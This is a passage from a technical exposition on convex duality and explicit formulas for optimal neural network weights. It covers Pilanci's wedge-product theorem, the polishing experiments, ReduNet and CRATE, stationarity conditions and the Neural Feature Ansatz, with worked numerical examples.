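where a Lasso over these 2n ramps and the constant c determines the coefficients.

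The proof uses the convex dual, a second optimization problem with one unknown rᵢ per training example instead of one per weight. For squared loss it is to maximize

2Σ rᵢyᵢ − Σ rᵢ², subject to |Σ rᵢφ(xᵢ)| ≤ λ for every possible neuron φ with ‖w‖ = 1.

Any list r that satisfies the constraints gives a lower bound on the objective of every network. At the optimum, the rᵢ are the network's residuals, and the constraints use λ to limit how closely any neuron can match them. If a neuron exceeded that limit, adding a little of it to the network would lower the loss by more than it raised the penalty.

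There are infinitely many constraints, one for each kink position t, but it is enough to check those at the training points. As t moves from one training point to the next, the same examples stay active, so the sum Σ rᵢφ(xᵢ) is linear in t and its absolute value is largest at one of the two points. To the left of all the points, the sum is constant because the free output bias makes the residuals add up to zero. Each remaining constraint corresponds to one term of the Lasso, so only 2n ramps are left.

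For example, take the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 0, 0 and 1, and set λ = 0.1. The single ramp max(0, x − 1) fits the labels exactly and has an objective of 0.2, all of it penalty. The Lasso does slightly better with

f(x) = 0.1·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, x − 1).

Its predictions are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the penalty is 0.16, for a total of 0.18. The residuals (0, −0.1, 0.1) satisfy all the constraints, and their dual objective is 2 × 0.1 − 0.02, also 0.18. Since the two values agree, no network of any width can do better. The theorem describes one optimal network, but there can be others. Here, the single neuron 0.8·max(0, x − 0.875) makes the same predictions and has the same total, but it bends between two training points.

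### How wide the network must be

The dual optimum is never above the network's best objective. The two are equal, a property called strong duality, only if the network has enough neurons. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) showed in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* that the required number is the number of nonzero terms in a solution of the convex problem. With n training examples, some solution has at most n + 1 nonzero terms, so n + 1 neurons are always enough, and often far fewer will do. For a narrower network, the dual optimum is still a lower bound, but the network may be unable to reach it.

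*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) applies the same count to a problem with one input. The convex version of that problem has exactly one solution, which helps in working out how the optimal networks of a given width connect to each other.

The one-input result predates the dual proof. Savarese and colleagues proved in 2019 that, among very wide ReLU networks that fit one-dimensional data exactly, one with the smallest weights is a linear spline, a curve made of straight pieces that meet at the data points. Ergen and Pilanci extended this to networks of finite width in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2020). When they trained networks on a small one-dimensional data set from small starting weights, the output was close to a linear spline and each neuron's kink coincided with a data point.

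### More inputs: from on/off patterns to corners

With several inputs, a neuron without a bias switches from off to on across a line, plane or higher-dimensional hyperplane through the origin. Many on/off patterns are therefore geometrically impossible, and their number cannot keep doubling with each further example, the possibility described in the introduction. Zeger and Pilanci, in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, give the example of the points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0). The first two lie in the same direction, so the neuron is always on for both or off for both. Besides the pattern where it is off for all three points, only three of the eight patterns can occur. For 100 points with two inputs, there are at most 200 patterns rather than 2¹⁰⁰.

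All weight vectors with the same pattern form a cone, and inside the cone the neuron's outputs on the training data are linear in w. Pilanci and Ergen used this in 2020 to replace the training problem with a convex one. The convex problem has two unknown vectors for each pattern, one for neurons with positive output weights and one for neurons with negative ones, and each vector must stay inside its cone. The penalty is the sum of the vectors' lengths, which sets most of them to zero. Each nonzero vector u becomes a neuron with input weights u/√‖u‖ and output weight ±√‖u‖.

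This finds the global optimum, but the solver returns only a list of numbers, with no explanation of where they came from. Pilanci's 2024 theorem describes which vectors can appear under a slightly different penalty, which uses the ℓ1 norm of each neuron's input weights instead of their Euclidean length ‖w‖. The ℓ1 norm is ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|, where d is the number of inputs.

The vectors with ‖w‖₁ = 1 form a shape with flat sides. For two inputs it is a diamond, and the cones cut its edges into straight pieces. On each piece the sum in the dual constraint is linear, so it is largest at a corner. With d inputs, a corner is where d − 1 boundaries meet. Each boundary is either w·xᵢ = 0, where the neuron switches on or off for training point xᵢ, or wⱼ = 0, where a coordinate of w is zero. The only neurons that matter are therefore those whose weight vectors are perpendicular to d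 − 1 vectors chosen from the training points and the coordinate axes.

### The wedge product

The wedge product gives a formula for these perpendicular vectors. For two vectors in the plane it is

a ∧ b = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The size of the wedge product a ∧ b is the area of the parallelogram with sides a and b. The product is positive if the shorter turn from a to b is counterclockwise and negative if it is clockwise. Swapping the vectors changes the sign, and a ∧ a = 0 because the parallelogram has no area. Half the wedge product is the signed area of the triangle with corners 0, a and b.

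In three dimensions, a ∧ b ∧ c gives the signed volume of the slanted box with edges a, b and c. In d dimensions, the wedge product of d vectors is their determinant, which gives the signed volume of the d-dimensional slanted box with those vectors as edges.

The wedge product of only d − 1 vectors describes a flat piece of a hyperplane, and one direction (up to sign) is perpendicular to that piece. The generalized cross product ×(x₁, …, x_{d−1}) is the vector in that direction whose length equals the size of the piece. In three dimensions it is the ordinary cross product. In two dimensions it is the single vector (a₁, a₂) rotated clockwise by 90°, which gives (a₂, −a₁). In any dimension, its dot product with an input x is the volume x ∧ x₁ ∧ … ∧ x_{d−1}.

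### The theorem for any number of inputs

For a two-layer network without biases and with the ℓ1 penalty, Pilanci proves that some optimal network has the form

f(x) = Σⱼ zⱼκⱼ(x), with κⱼ(x) = (x ∧ x_{j₁} ∧ … ∧ x_{j_{d−1}})₊ / ‖x_{j₁} ∧ … ∧ x_{j_{d−1}}‖₁.

The subscript + stands for ReLU. The sum runs over all choices of d − 1 vectors from the training points and the coordinate axes, in both orientations. The coefficients zⱼ solve a Lasso problem, and the network must have at least as many neurons as there are nonzero coefficients. Each neuron's weights are a multiple of the generalized cross product of its chosen vectors.

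Each neuron's output is proportional to the input's distance from the plane through the origin and a few chosen training points if the input is on one side of that plane, and zero if it is on the other. The numerator is the volume of a box and the denominator depends only on the box's base, so their ratio is proportional to the box's height, which is the distance from the plane. If the denominator used the Euclidean norm, the ratio would equal that distance.

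Suppose there are two inputs and the chosen point is x′ = (2, 1). The neuron's weights point in the direction (1, −2), and the feature is

κ(x) = (x ∧ x′)₊/‖x′‖₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂)/3.

The feature is 0 at (2, 1) and everywhere else on the line through that point and the origin. At (3, 4) the wedge product is 3 − 8 = −5, so ReLU makes the feature 0. At (4, 1) the wedge product is 4 − 2 = 2 and the feature is 2/3, while the actual distance from the line is 2/√5, or about 0.89. The opposite orientation swaps the two sides, so the feature is 5/3 at (3, 4) and 0 at (4, 1).

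When a neuron has three inputs, two training points determine the direction of its weights. For (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), that direction is their cross product, (1, −1, 1). The input (2, 0, 1) forms a parallelepiped of volume 3 with the two points. Dividing the volume by the base area, √3, gives the input's distance from the plane spanned by the two points, which is √3. Dividing instead by the ℓ1 norm of the cross product, 3, gives a feature value of 1.

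The coefficients can have a formula too. Suppose it is known which features have nonzero coefficients and what the signs of those coefficients are. If K is the table of these features' values on the training data and s is the list of signs, then for squared loss

z = (KᵀK)⁻¹(Kᵀy − λs),

provided the features are linearly independent. This closely resembles the ridge formula. For the two ramps in the one-input example, where the constant happens to be zero, it gives 0.1 and 0.7 as before.

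The weights are therefore explicit except for the discrete choice of which training points to use and with which signs. The data and λ determine that choice without reference to a trained network, so the formula is more than a self-consistency condition. But finding the right choice requires solving an optimization problem, and the number of candidates grows steeply with the number of inputs.

The number of points per neuron also grows with the number of inputs. A neuron with two inputs needs one point, but a neuron that reads a 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 inputs and needs up to 783. "A few training points" is accurate only when the neuron has few inputs or the data lie in a low-dimensional space.

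### Four points and up to twelve neurons

Pilanci illustrates the geometry with four training points, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), in the limit of very small λ. He draws the lines where the optimal first-layer neurons switch on.

A two-layer network without biases has two such lines. Each passes through the origin and a training point, so they are the horizontal and vertical axes, which divide the plane into four sectors.

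A third layer adds two diagonal lines, which makes eight sectors. The theorem covers a network of parallel branches, each with one neuron per hidden layer. The neuron in the second hidden layer can compare the first neuron's response to the input with its response to a training point, so first-layer neurons can be perpendicular to the difference between two training points, not only to the points themselves. For example, the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a diagonal through the origin.

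With biases, the lines no longer have to pass through the origin. The two-layer network, trained with ordinary weight decay, then has six neurons, one for the line through each pair of points: the square's four sides and two diagonals. With three layers and biases, a line through two points can also shift sideways to pass through another training point. Pilanci counts 12 first-layer neurons, although these rules produce only ten distinct lines for such a symmetrical square.

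### What is exact and what is approximate

The theorem for any number of inputs is exact only for the ℓ1 penalty, which few developers use. With λ = 1 again and no biases, the two training points from the ridge regression example, (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label 2, show what changes under ordinary weight decay.

With the ℓ1 penalty, the best network is the single neuron max(0, x₁), which predicts 1 for both points. Its objective is 3, the sum of a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 2. Its weights, (1, 0), are perpendicular to the second coordinate axis but to neither training point. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts the axes as points, but with so little data the formula for the hidden neuron contains no training point.

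With ordinary weight decay, the best network is the single neuron from the introduction whose input and output weights multiply to u = (0.8, 0.6). Its residuals are 0.2 and 0.6, and its objective is 2.4. The dual objective for these residuals is also 2.4, so no wider network can do better. This neuron is not perpendicular to either training point or either axis. If every neuron has to be perpendicular to a training point, the lowest possible objective is 4.

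The formula fails here because the unit vectors now form a circle instead of a diamond. On an arc, a linear function can be largest in the middle rather than at an end. Two training points leave arcs as wide as 135 degrees, so the middle can be far from both ends. More points in different directions cut the circle into shorter arcs, so the values at the ends are close to the best value.

Let ε be the largest distance between two unit weight vectors that switch on the same training points. Pilanci shows that if ε is below 1, the best objective with wedge-product neurons is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the true optimum, which is at most about 11% too high for ε = 0.1. When neurons have biases, each neuron's plane passes through d training points and need not contain the origin. A similar bound holds for these neurons if the data are well spread as seen from every training point.

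The bound applies only to the objective, so a network of wedge-product neurons can be nearly as good as the best network and still have quite different weights. Pilanci showed how large such differences can be by solving the convex problem with each of the two penalties on a data set of two interlocking spirals, using λ = 0.0001. The two classifiers divided the plane almost identically, but the one with the ℓ1 penalty had 17 neurons and the one with weight decay had 423.

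### Deeper layers make the formula recursive

For deep networks, Pilanci applies the two-layer result to two neighboring layers at a time and holds the others fixed. He replaces each pair with one that gives the same outputs on the training data, so the loss does not change. With a suitable ℓ1 penalty, this shows that some optimal network has wedge-product weights in its odd-numbered layers. The theorem gives no such formula for the even-numbered ones.

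The points in these wedge products are no longer training examples once the formula moves past the first layer. They are the activations that the training examples produce in the layer below. Suppose that the first layer has two neurons, built from the points a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3). It turns an input x into the pair

h(x) = (max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)).

The training point c = (4, 1) becomes h(c) = (2, 11). A neuron in a later layer that uses this point computes the positive part of h(x) ∧ h(c), which is

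max(0, 11·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) − 2·max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)).

This expression is zero at (4, 1) and 10 at (6, 1). It already involves three training points and nested ReLUs, and each further layer puts expressions like it inside another wedge product. Someone who knew all the chosen points and scale factors could still compute such weights from the data, layer by layer. But the formula soon becomes too long to read, and distances in a hidden layer no longer correspond to distances between the original inputs.

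For ordinary weight decay, the result is weaker. Some network with wedge-product weights in all layers has the same loss as the optimal network, and its weight-decay penalty is at most 2/(1 − ε) times the optimal one, where ε must also bound the spread of the activations in the hidden layers. With ε = 0.1, the penalty could be 2.2 times the optimal one. Even with perfectly spread data, the factor would be 2, because the pairs of layers overlap and the proof counts their weights twice. The theorem therefore guarantees that a network of this form can fit the data equally well with at most a moderately larger penalty, but not that the best network has this form.

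This result also doesn't provide a way to find the points for a network of arbitrary depth. For a two-layer network, the Lasso finds them. Zeger and Pilanci explain that the same duality argument leaves a gap between the dual optimum and the true optimum in an ordinary deep network, where layers follow one another. The argument closes the gap for parallel networks, which add up the outputs of many separate smaller networks. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) includes convolutional networks and transformers among the parallel designs with such convex versions, though in practice researchers sample the on/off patterns instead of listing them all.

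### Neurons as detectors

Pilanci argues that an optimal neuron's weights are perpendicular to the training points that define it, so its output for those points is zero. This is quite different from the common picture of a neuron as a detector whose weights resemble the inputs it responds to, an idea that comes partly from cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. In the two-input example above, the neuron built from (2, 1) does not respond to (2, 1), so anyone who tried to understand it by collecting the examples that activate it most strongly would miss the one that determines its weights.

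This conflicts with the detector picture less than it seems to. Among inputs of the same length, a ReLU neuron without a bias responds most to those that point in the direction of its weights, so the neuron with weights (1, −2) is still a detector for that direction. Pilanci's formula explains why the network uses this direction: it places the neuron's boundary exactly on a training point. He compares this to the support vector machine, an older classifier determined by a few training examples.

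A weight vector can also be perpendicular to some training points and a sum of others, as in the dual form of ridge regression. Ergen and Pilanci derived exact formulas for a case in which both happen, under ordinary weight decay. Suppose that all training examples have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, which requires at least as many inputs as examples. Without biases, the best network then needs at most two neurons, one for the positive labels and one for the negative labels. For the first, the product of input and output weights is

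u = (1 − λ/P) Σ yᵢxᵢ, with P = √(Σ yᵢ²),

where both sums include only the examples with positive labels. If P is less than λ, the neuron disappears. The other neuron follows the same formula with the signs reversed.

For instance, let the examples be (1, 0, 0) with label 3, (0, 1, 0) with label 4 and (0, 0, 1) with label −2, and let λ = 1. Then P = 5 and u = (2.4, 3.2, 0). This neuron points toward the two examples with positive labels and outputs zero for the third. It is the kind of detector the common picture describes, and it is a global optimum with an explicit formula. Pilanci's bound for weight decay does not cover such data, because three examples leave the possible weight vectors too widely spread. The bound becomes useful when there are many more examples than input dimensions.

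## Do trained networks follow the geometric formula, and can networks be built from formulas?

The wedge-product theorems describe the best possible network, but ordinary training may stop at a worse one. Pilanci therefore devised polishing, which replaces a trained network's neurons with exact wedge products. Other researchers skip training and calculate each layer's weights from a formula.

### How polishing works

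The difficult part of Pilanci's formula is choosing the training points for each neuron. Polishing takes this choice from a network that gradient descent has already trained. Let r be the number of dimensions that the training examples span, which is at most the number of inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the dot product of each neuron's weights with every training example.
2. For each neuron, pick the r − 1 examples whose dot products are closest to zero.
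3. Replace the neuron's weights with the generalized cross product of those examples, which is exactly perpendicular to all of them.
4. Refit the weights of the next layer, and then the relative scale of the layers.

For example, suppose a trained neuron has weights (0.5, −0.9) and the training points are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 1). The dot products are 0.1, −2.2 and 1.1, so polishing uses (2, 1) and replaces the weights with a multiple of (1, −2). This turns the neuron by only 2.5 degrees.

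With more inputs, the turn can be much larger. Suppose a neuron has weights (0, 0, 1) and its two closest examples are (1, 0, 0.01) and (1, 0.01, −0.01). Their dot products with the weights are only 0.01 and −0.01, but their cross product points almost along (0, 2, 1), 63 degrees from the original weights. The two examples are nearly parallel, so the small difference between them determines the direction of the cross product. Small dot products in a trained network therefore don't guarantee that polishing will turn its neurons only slightly.

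Polishing takes little computation. Calculating the dot products takes about as much work as passing the training data through the layer once, and each replacement requires solving one system of linear equations.

### Tests on images, text and house prices

Pilanci's image test was to tell airplanes from birds in CIFAR, a collection of small color photographs. The network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small neurons (filters) to every patch of an image, followed by two ordinary layers with 512 hidden neurons. He trained it for 20 passes through the data with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, at several learning rates. He then polished the first layer, held it fixed, and refitted the second layer by convex optimization. Average accuracy over five runs rose on both training and unseen images. Each first-layer filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colors, or 27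 numbers, so 26 image patches are enough to determine its direction.

The text test used a two-layer ReLU network that predicts the next character from the previous 16. It was trained on 650,000 characters from Wikipedia's article on neural networks and the articles it links to. Polishing the first layer and refitting the last lowered the average perplexity over eight runs, but only when the network had enough neurons. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible next characters, so lower is better.

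Pilanci ran a third test 100 times on the Boston house price data that Saunders and colleagues had used for ridge regression. Polishing again reduced the error when the network had enough neurons. Pilanci also tried other pairs of CIFAR classes, a three-layer network without convolutions, and different AdamW settings, and he reports consistent improvements. One bad choice of settings is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But many of these runs lasted only 5 to 20 passes through the data, so longer training may have improved AdamW's results.

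### Does the improvement come from the wedge products?

Polishing both replaces the neurons and refits the next layer. The refit finds the best next layer for the given neurons, whereas AdamW stops after a fixed number of steps. Refitting alone could therefore lower the training loss.

The need for many neurons also fits this explanation, because a wide layer of random neurons often contains enough different features for a good fit. Pilanci's main comparisons are between the AdamW-trained network and the polished, refitted network. They show that the procedure as a whole helps, but not how much of the gain comes from the wedge products. A clean experiment would refit the next layer three times, once each on the outputs of the trained neurons, the polished neurons, and neurons perpendicular to randomly chosen training points.

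He also examined the neurons before polishing. In the Boston test, many dot products between trained neurons and training examples were only about 0.001 to 0.01, with all vectors scaled to length 1. This is weak evidence that training had nearly found the formula, because random neurons would also produce some small dot products. Each house has 13 features. If the house vectors were spread evenly over all directions, a random neuron would have a dot product within 0.01 of zero with about 2.7% of them, or 14 of the 506 houses. The formula requires only 12 such houses per neuron, or 13 with a bias. This benchmark is rough because real houses are not spread evenly.

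Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a control in *Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks*. They chose training points at random, computed the points' generalized cross product, and used it only to decide which examples switch a neuron on. A convex fit then determined the neuron's weights. They compared this with the same fit using directions drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, independently of the data.

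With 200 on/off patterns for each method, the directions built from training points produced a network that captured the shape of a 160-point spiral better. Wang and colleagues also tested networks of 50 neurons on tasks such as classifying movie reviews and heart recordings, with 200 to 2,000 training examples and five runs each. For the text tasks, a language model converted each text into a list of numbers. Accuracy varied much less between runs for both convex methods than for AdamW, especially with little data.

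The Gaussian version shares this stability, so the stability comes from convex fitting rather than from wedge products. Wang and colleagues claim the best test accuracy for their geometric method on only some of the data sets. The convex fit determines the final weights, so the experiment tests whether training points are a good guide to on/off patterns, but not whether the weights should be wedge products.

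### The cost of an exact search

Polishing relies on a guess about which points each neuron should use. Finding the true optimum requires solving a Lasso with a column for every possible choice. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, there are about 3 × 10²¹ ways to choose nine points, so a computer listing a billion of them per second would need about 90,000 years.

A better algorithm would probably not eliminate the exponential growth with the number of input dimensions, which Pilanci notes is unavoidable unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms. For a fixed number of dimensions, computation grows only polynomially with the number of examples, though with ten dimensions that is still roughly the ninth power. Zeger and Pilanci contrast this with training without weight decay, which is NP-hard even for a fixed number of dimensions if the network is narrower than a certain critical width.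 Adding a penalty on the weights can thus make the optimum easier to find, at least in theory.

The search is practical when the data have few dimensions. If the 1,000 examples lay in a three-dimensional subspace, the search would cover only 499,500 pairs of points. Pilanci suggests neural radiance fields, networks that model a three-dimensional scene, as a natural application because their data have few dimensions.

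He also points to convolutional networks, where a filter reads only a small patch. The small patch size helps less than it seems to, because every image contains many patches. A 3-by-3 filter on gray images needs only eight patches, but 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels contain 900,000, and there are about 10⁴³ ways to choose eight of them.

A more general shortcut is to search only a random sample of the candidates. Zeger and Pilanci describe a 2024 result by Kim and Pilanci showing that, for n examples with d inputs, a sample of about (n/d)·log n on/off patterns is enough to guarantee an objective within a factor of √(log n) of the optimum. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 examples with ten inputs would need about 690 patterns, and the objective could be up to 2.6 times the optimum. Sampling makes the calculation feasible, but its guarantee is much weaker than the original theorem's.

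Wang and colleagues argue for building the sample from training points because random Gaussian directions can easily miss some on/off patterns. With 100 points and two inputs, there are 200 possible patterns, each belonging to a cone of weight vectors, and a Gaussian direction lands in the narrowest cone with a probability on the order of 1 in 20,000. If one instead picks a training point at random and turns it by 90 degrees in a random direction, every pattern has the same probability, 1 in 200, and finding all 200 takes about 1,200 draws on average. They prove the equal probabilities only for two inputs but expect an advantage in higher dimensions too.

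None of this has yet produced a large modern network with wedge-product weights. The March 2026 review by Zeger and Pilanci covers convex versions of larger architectures, but the experiments it presents in detail train two-layer networks. One forecasts trading on the New York Stock Exchange from 4,276 training examples, and another predicts a heart signal from its last three values. *Geometric Algebra Planes*, by Sivgin, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, presents models of three-dimensional volumes that can be trained with convex optimization. Geometric algebra inspired their design, but their weights still come from training. Pilanci left applications to popular pretrained models for future research.

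### How much data the approximation needs

The guarantee for ordinary weight decay is useful only if ε, the spread of unit weight vectors with the same on/off pattern, is small. Pilanci proves that for n Gaussian examples in d dimensions, with high probability,

ε ≤ 9(d/n)^(1/4).

He states that a more refined proof would reduce the constant from 9 to 1. Even then, ε = 0.1 would require 10,000 examples per dimension. With the 9 he proves, it requires about 66 million.

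MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, or 77 images per dimension. For Gaussian data of that size, the smaller constant gives ε = 0.34, so the wedge-product network's objective could be up to 51% above the optimum. The larger constant gives no guarantee.

The bound is probably pessimistic. With two inputs, 32 examples in evenly spaced directions already bring ε below 0.1, whereas the bound with the smaller constant requires 20,000. Real images also have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels. But adding data to make the formula more accurate also makes the right points harder to find. In ten dimensions, 10,000 examples per dimension make 100,000 examples, and there are about 3 × 10³⁹ ways to choose nine of them.

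### Several best networks, and whether training finds one

A trained network can also differ from the formula because, as in the earlier example with one input, there may be several optimal networks. Suppose that the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 3, and use the ℓ1 penalty with λ = 1 and no biases. One optimal network is the single neuron

max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂).

It predicts 2 for both points, so the squared errors add up to 2, the penalty is 8, and the objective is 10. The two-neuron network

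max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, 2x₂)

makes the same predictions and has the same penalty. Both of its neurons are perpendicular to a training point, as the theorem requires. The single neuron is perpendicular to neither training point and neither axis, yet it is just as good. The dual problem confirms that no network does better than 10.

The two networks are different functions, since at (1, −1) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. Training could reach either one, so a neuron may not match the formula even when training has reached the optimum.

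All optimal networks can be recovered from the solutions of the convex problem by swapping, splitting and merging neurons. Describing that whole set with wedge products is still an open problem, according to Pilanci. For networks with one input, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) proved that the solution is unique under assumptions including that the penalty covers the biases.

In small experiments, gradient descent often missed the optimum. On a two-dimensional spiral, Pilanci trained a two-layer network with weight decay and used the dual problem to calculate the lowest possible objective. Training ended far above this minimum, and polishing lowered the objective considerably. In the heart-signal experiment that Zeger and Pilanci describe, gradient descent at several learning rates ended with a higher training objective and worse predictions than convex optimization. On the stock exchange data,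 convex optimization had the lowest error overall and gave the same result from every random start, while gradient descent's results varied.

Every stationary point where gradient descent can stop solves a restricted version of the convex problem, in which certain variables must be zero and so only some on/off patterns are allowed. A network stuck there has the best weights for those patterns. But the path of training selected the patterns, so this is only a self-consistency condition.

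### Weights that are sums of training examples

One can avoid the gap between formula and training by computing the weights from a formula instead of training them. Wu, Masoomi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Layer-wise Networks Have Closed-Form Weights*, build a classifier this way, one layer at a time. Each layer has one set of weights per class, which is the sum of the layer's inputs over the training examples of that class, multiplied by a common factor.

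In place of ReLU, each layer uses a Gaussian feature map, which turns an example into an infinitely long list of numbers. The calculation never needs the list itself, only dot products between pairs of lists, which are

exp(−D²/(2σ²)).

Here D is the distance between the two examples after the layer has applied its weights, and σ is an adjustable width. The dot product measures similarity, and is 1 for examples in the same place and close to 0 for distant ones. The next layer's weights add up these scores, so each example gets one number per class, equal to its total similarity to that class's training examples.

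For example, four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and belong alternately to classes A and B. With a width that gives neighbors a similarity of 0.1, points farther apart have almost none. The total similarities to the two classes are as follows.

| Point | Class | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | B | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 0.1 | 1.0 |

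No single threshold on the original line separates A from B, but the classes form two tight clusters in the new coordinates. If the next layer has a width of 0.3, the similarity is about 0.95 within each class and below 0.001 between the classes.

Wu and colleagues prove that suitable widths always exist as long as no two identical examples have different labels. With these widths, each layer increases a measure of class separation, which approaches its maximum as the number of layers grows. In the limit, the similarity is 1 for any two training examples of the same class and 0 for any two of different classes. The designer can stop adding layers when the measure is close enough to its maximum.

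These weights are easier to trace to the data than those of ridge regression, because every example in a class has the same coefficient and computing the weights doesn't require solving a system of equations. But the theorem concerns only the training examples. It would hold even if the labels were random, so it cannot guarantee correct answers on new data. The network also differs too much from a standard ReLU network to explain weights learned by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a brain could learn without sending errors backward through its layers, and they claim only that such learning is possible in theory.

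### ReduNet and CRATE

ReduNet, which Yi Ma's research group introduced in 2021, calculates its weights from a different principle, that the examples as a whole should spread out while each class stays compact. If the columns of Z are the examples, their spread is ½ log det(I + αZZᵀ), where det is the determinant and α is a constant. The objective is the spread of all examples minus the average spread within the classes.

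Each layer is one gradient step on this objective. The step changes the examples themselves, whereas ordinary training changes the weights. An example z from class j moves by

η(Ez − γⱼCⱼz), with E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹ and Cⱼ = αⱼ(I + αⱼZⱼZⱼᵀ)⁻¹.

Here η is the step size, Zⱼ contains the examples of class j, and γⱼ is that class's share of the data. The layer then rescales each example to length 1. The matrices E and Cⱼ are the layer's weights, and both contain an inverse much like the one in the ridge formula. E pushes all examples apart, and Cⱼ counteracts this within a class. The class of a new example is unknown, so the layer estimates it from the sizes of the vectors Cⱼz.

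For instance, suppose two classes have one example each, (1, 0) and a unit vector at 60 degrees to it. With α = 1, α₁ = α₂ = 2 and η = 1, the first layer moves (1, 0) by (0.13, −0.12), which turns it about 6 degrees away from the other example. The other example turns equally far in the opposite direction, so the angle between them grows to about 72 degrees. Further layers bring it closer to 90 degrees.

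ReduNet's formula is explicit, and every matrix in it has a known purpose. But each layer's weights depend on how all the earlier layers transformed the training data, so the formula becomes unreadable as layers are added, as Pilanci's does. The group demonstrated ReduNet on small problems such as recognizing handwritten digits.

To compete on harder tasks, the group gave up the formula for the weights. The layers of CRATE, a transformer from 2023, take their form from a related objective. One part of each layer compresses the pieces of an image toward a few low-dimensional subspaces, and another makes the result sparse, meaning that most of its numbers are zero. The derivation explains what each layer is for, but gradient descent still learns the weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, CRATE classified about 71% of images correctly, and an ordinary vision transformer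 of similar size about 72%. A larger version from 2024, CRATE-α, reached about 85% after initial training on a bigger collection.

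## What must a network's weights satisfy once training has converged?

For most networks, nobody can solve for the path that training takes, and training need not end at the global optimum. But once training has converged, the gradient of the training objective is zero. With weight decay, this condition alone makes every weight matrix a sum with one term per training example.

### A weight matrix as a sum over examples

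Take any layer with weight matrix W. For training example i, let hᵢ be the layer's input and ℓᵢ the loss. The error signal δᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. It shows how the loss would change if each neuron's weighted sum were slightly larger. The derivation takes three lines:

J = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ + (λ/2)‖W‖² (the objective)

(1/n) Σ δᵢhᵢᵀ + λW = 0 (its slopes with respect to W, set to zero)

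W = −(1/nλ) Σ δᵢhᵢᵀ (solved for W)

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This objective averages the loss over the n examples and halves the penalty, which only rescales λ.

Each term δᵢhᵢᵀ is a matrix with the same shape as W. Its entry for neuron j and input k is neuron j's error signal times input k. A weight is therefore large and positive if its input tended to be high on examples where a higher neuron output would have reduced the loss.

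The single ReLU neuron from the introduction provides a check. With two examples, λ = 1 means the same under both conventions, and the best weights are w = (0.8, 0.6) and v = 1. The residuals are 0.2 and 0.6, so the error signals are −0.4 and −1.2, and the condition gives

w = ½ × (0.4 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (1, 1)) = (0.8, 0.6).

The output weight has the same error signals, but its inputs are the neuron's outputs, 0.8 and 1.4. Its value is ½ × (0.4 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 1.4) = 1, as it should be.

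The condition also explains why some weights are zero. Every row of W is a combination of the layer's inputs, so if a pixel is zero in every training image, all the first-layer weights attached to it are zero after convergence.

### Why this is not an explicit formula

The sum looks like the dual form of ridge regression, but it is only a self-consistency condition, because each layer's error signals depend on the layers above it and its inputs depend on the layers below.

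It also has more than one solution. In the example, w = (0, 0) and v = 0 satisfy it too, because both sides are then zero. That network outputs 0 for every input, and its objective is 5 instead of 2.4.

A self-consistency condition can sometimes be solved by repeated guessing. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) does this for two-layer networks trained with weight decay and added random noise. It replaces the other neurons' influence on a given neuron with an average, calculates how the neuron would behave, and adjusts the average until the neurons reproduce it. The calculation uses only the training data and settings, but it gives a probability distribution for a neuron's weights, not the weights of a particular network. The basic version roughly predicted how much data a network needs before it starts to learn the relevant features, but greatly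 underestimated how much the network's predictions then improve. The theory matched the measured errors only after Göring and colleagues allowed it to strengthen individual inputs.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Another line of work started from measurements. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) compared two tables of numbers from a trained network.

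The first is WᵀW, which they call the neural feature matrix. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input, so the diagonal shows which inputs the layer uses most. Rotating or reordering the neurons changes W but not WᵀW, so working with WᵀW avoids much of the ambiguity described in the introduction.

The second is the average gradient outer product,

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

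where ∇f(hᵢ) lists the slopes of the network's output with respect to the layer's inputs. The diagonal entries of G show how sensitive the output is to each input, on average over the training data.

The Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that WᵀW is proportional to a power of G, meaning that a layer gives large weights to the inputs that most affect the network's output. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution.) The 2022 paper uses G itself, and later work often uses the square root of G.

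Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998.

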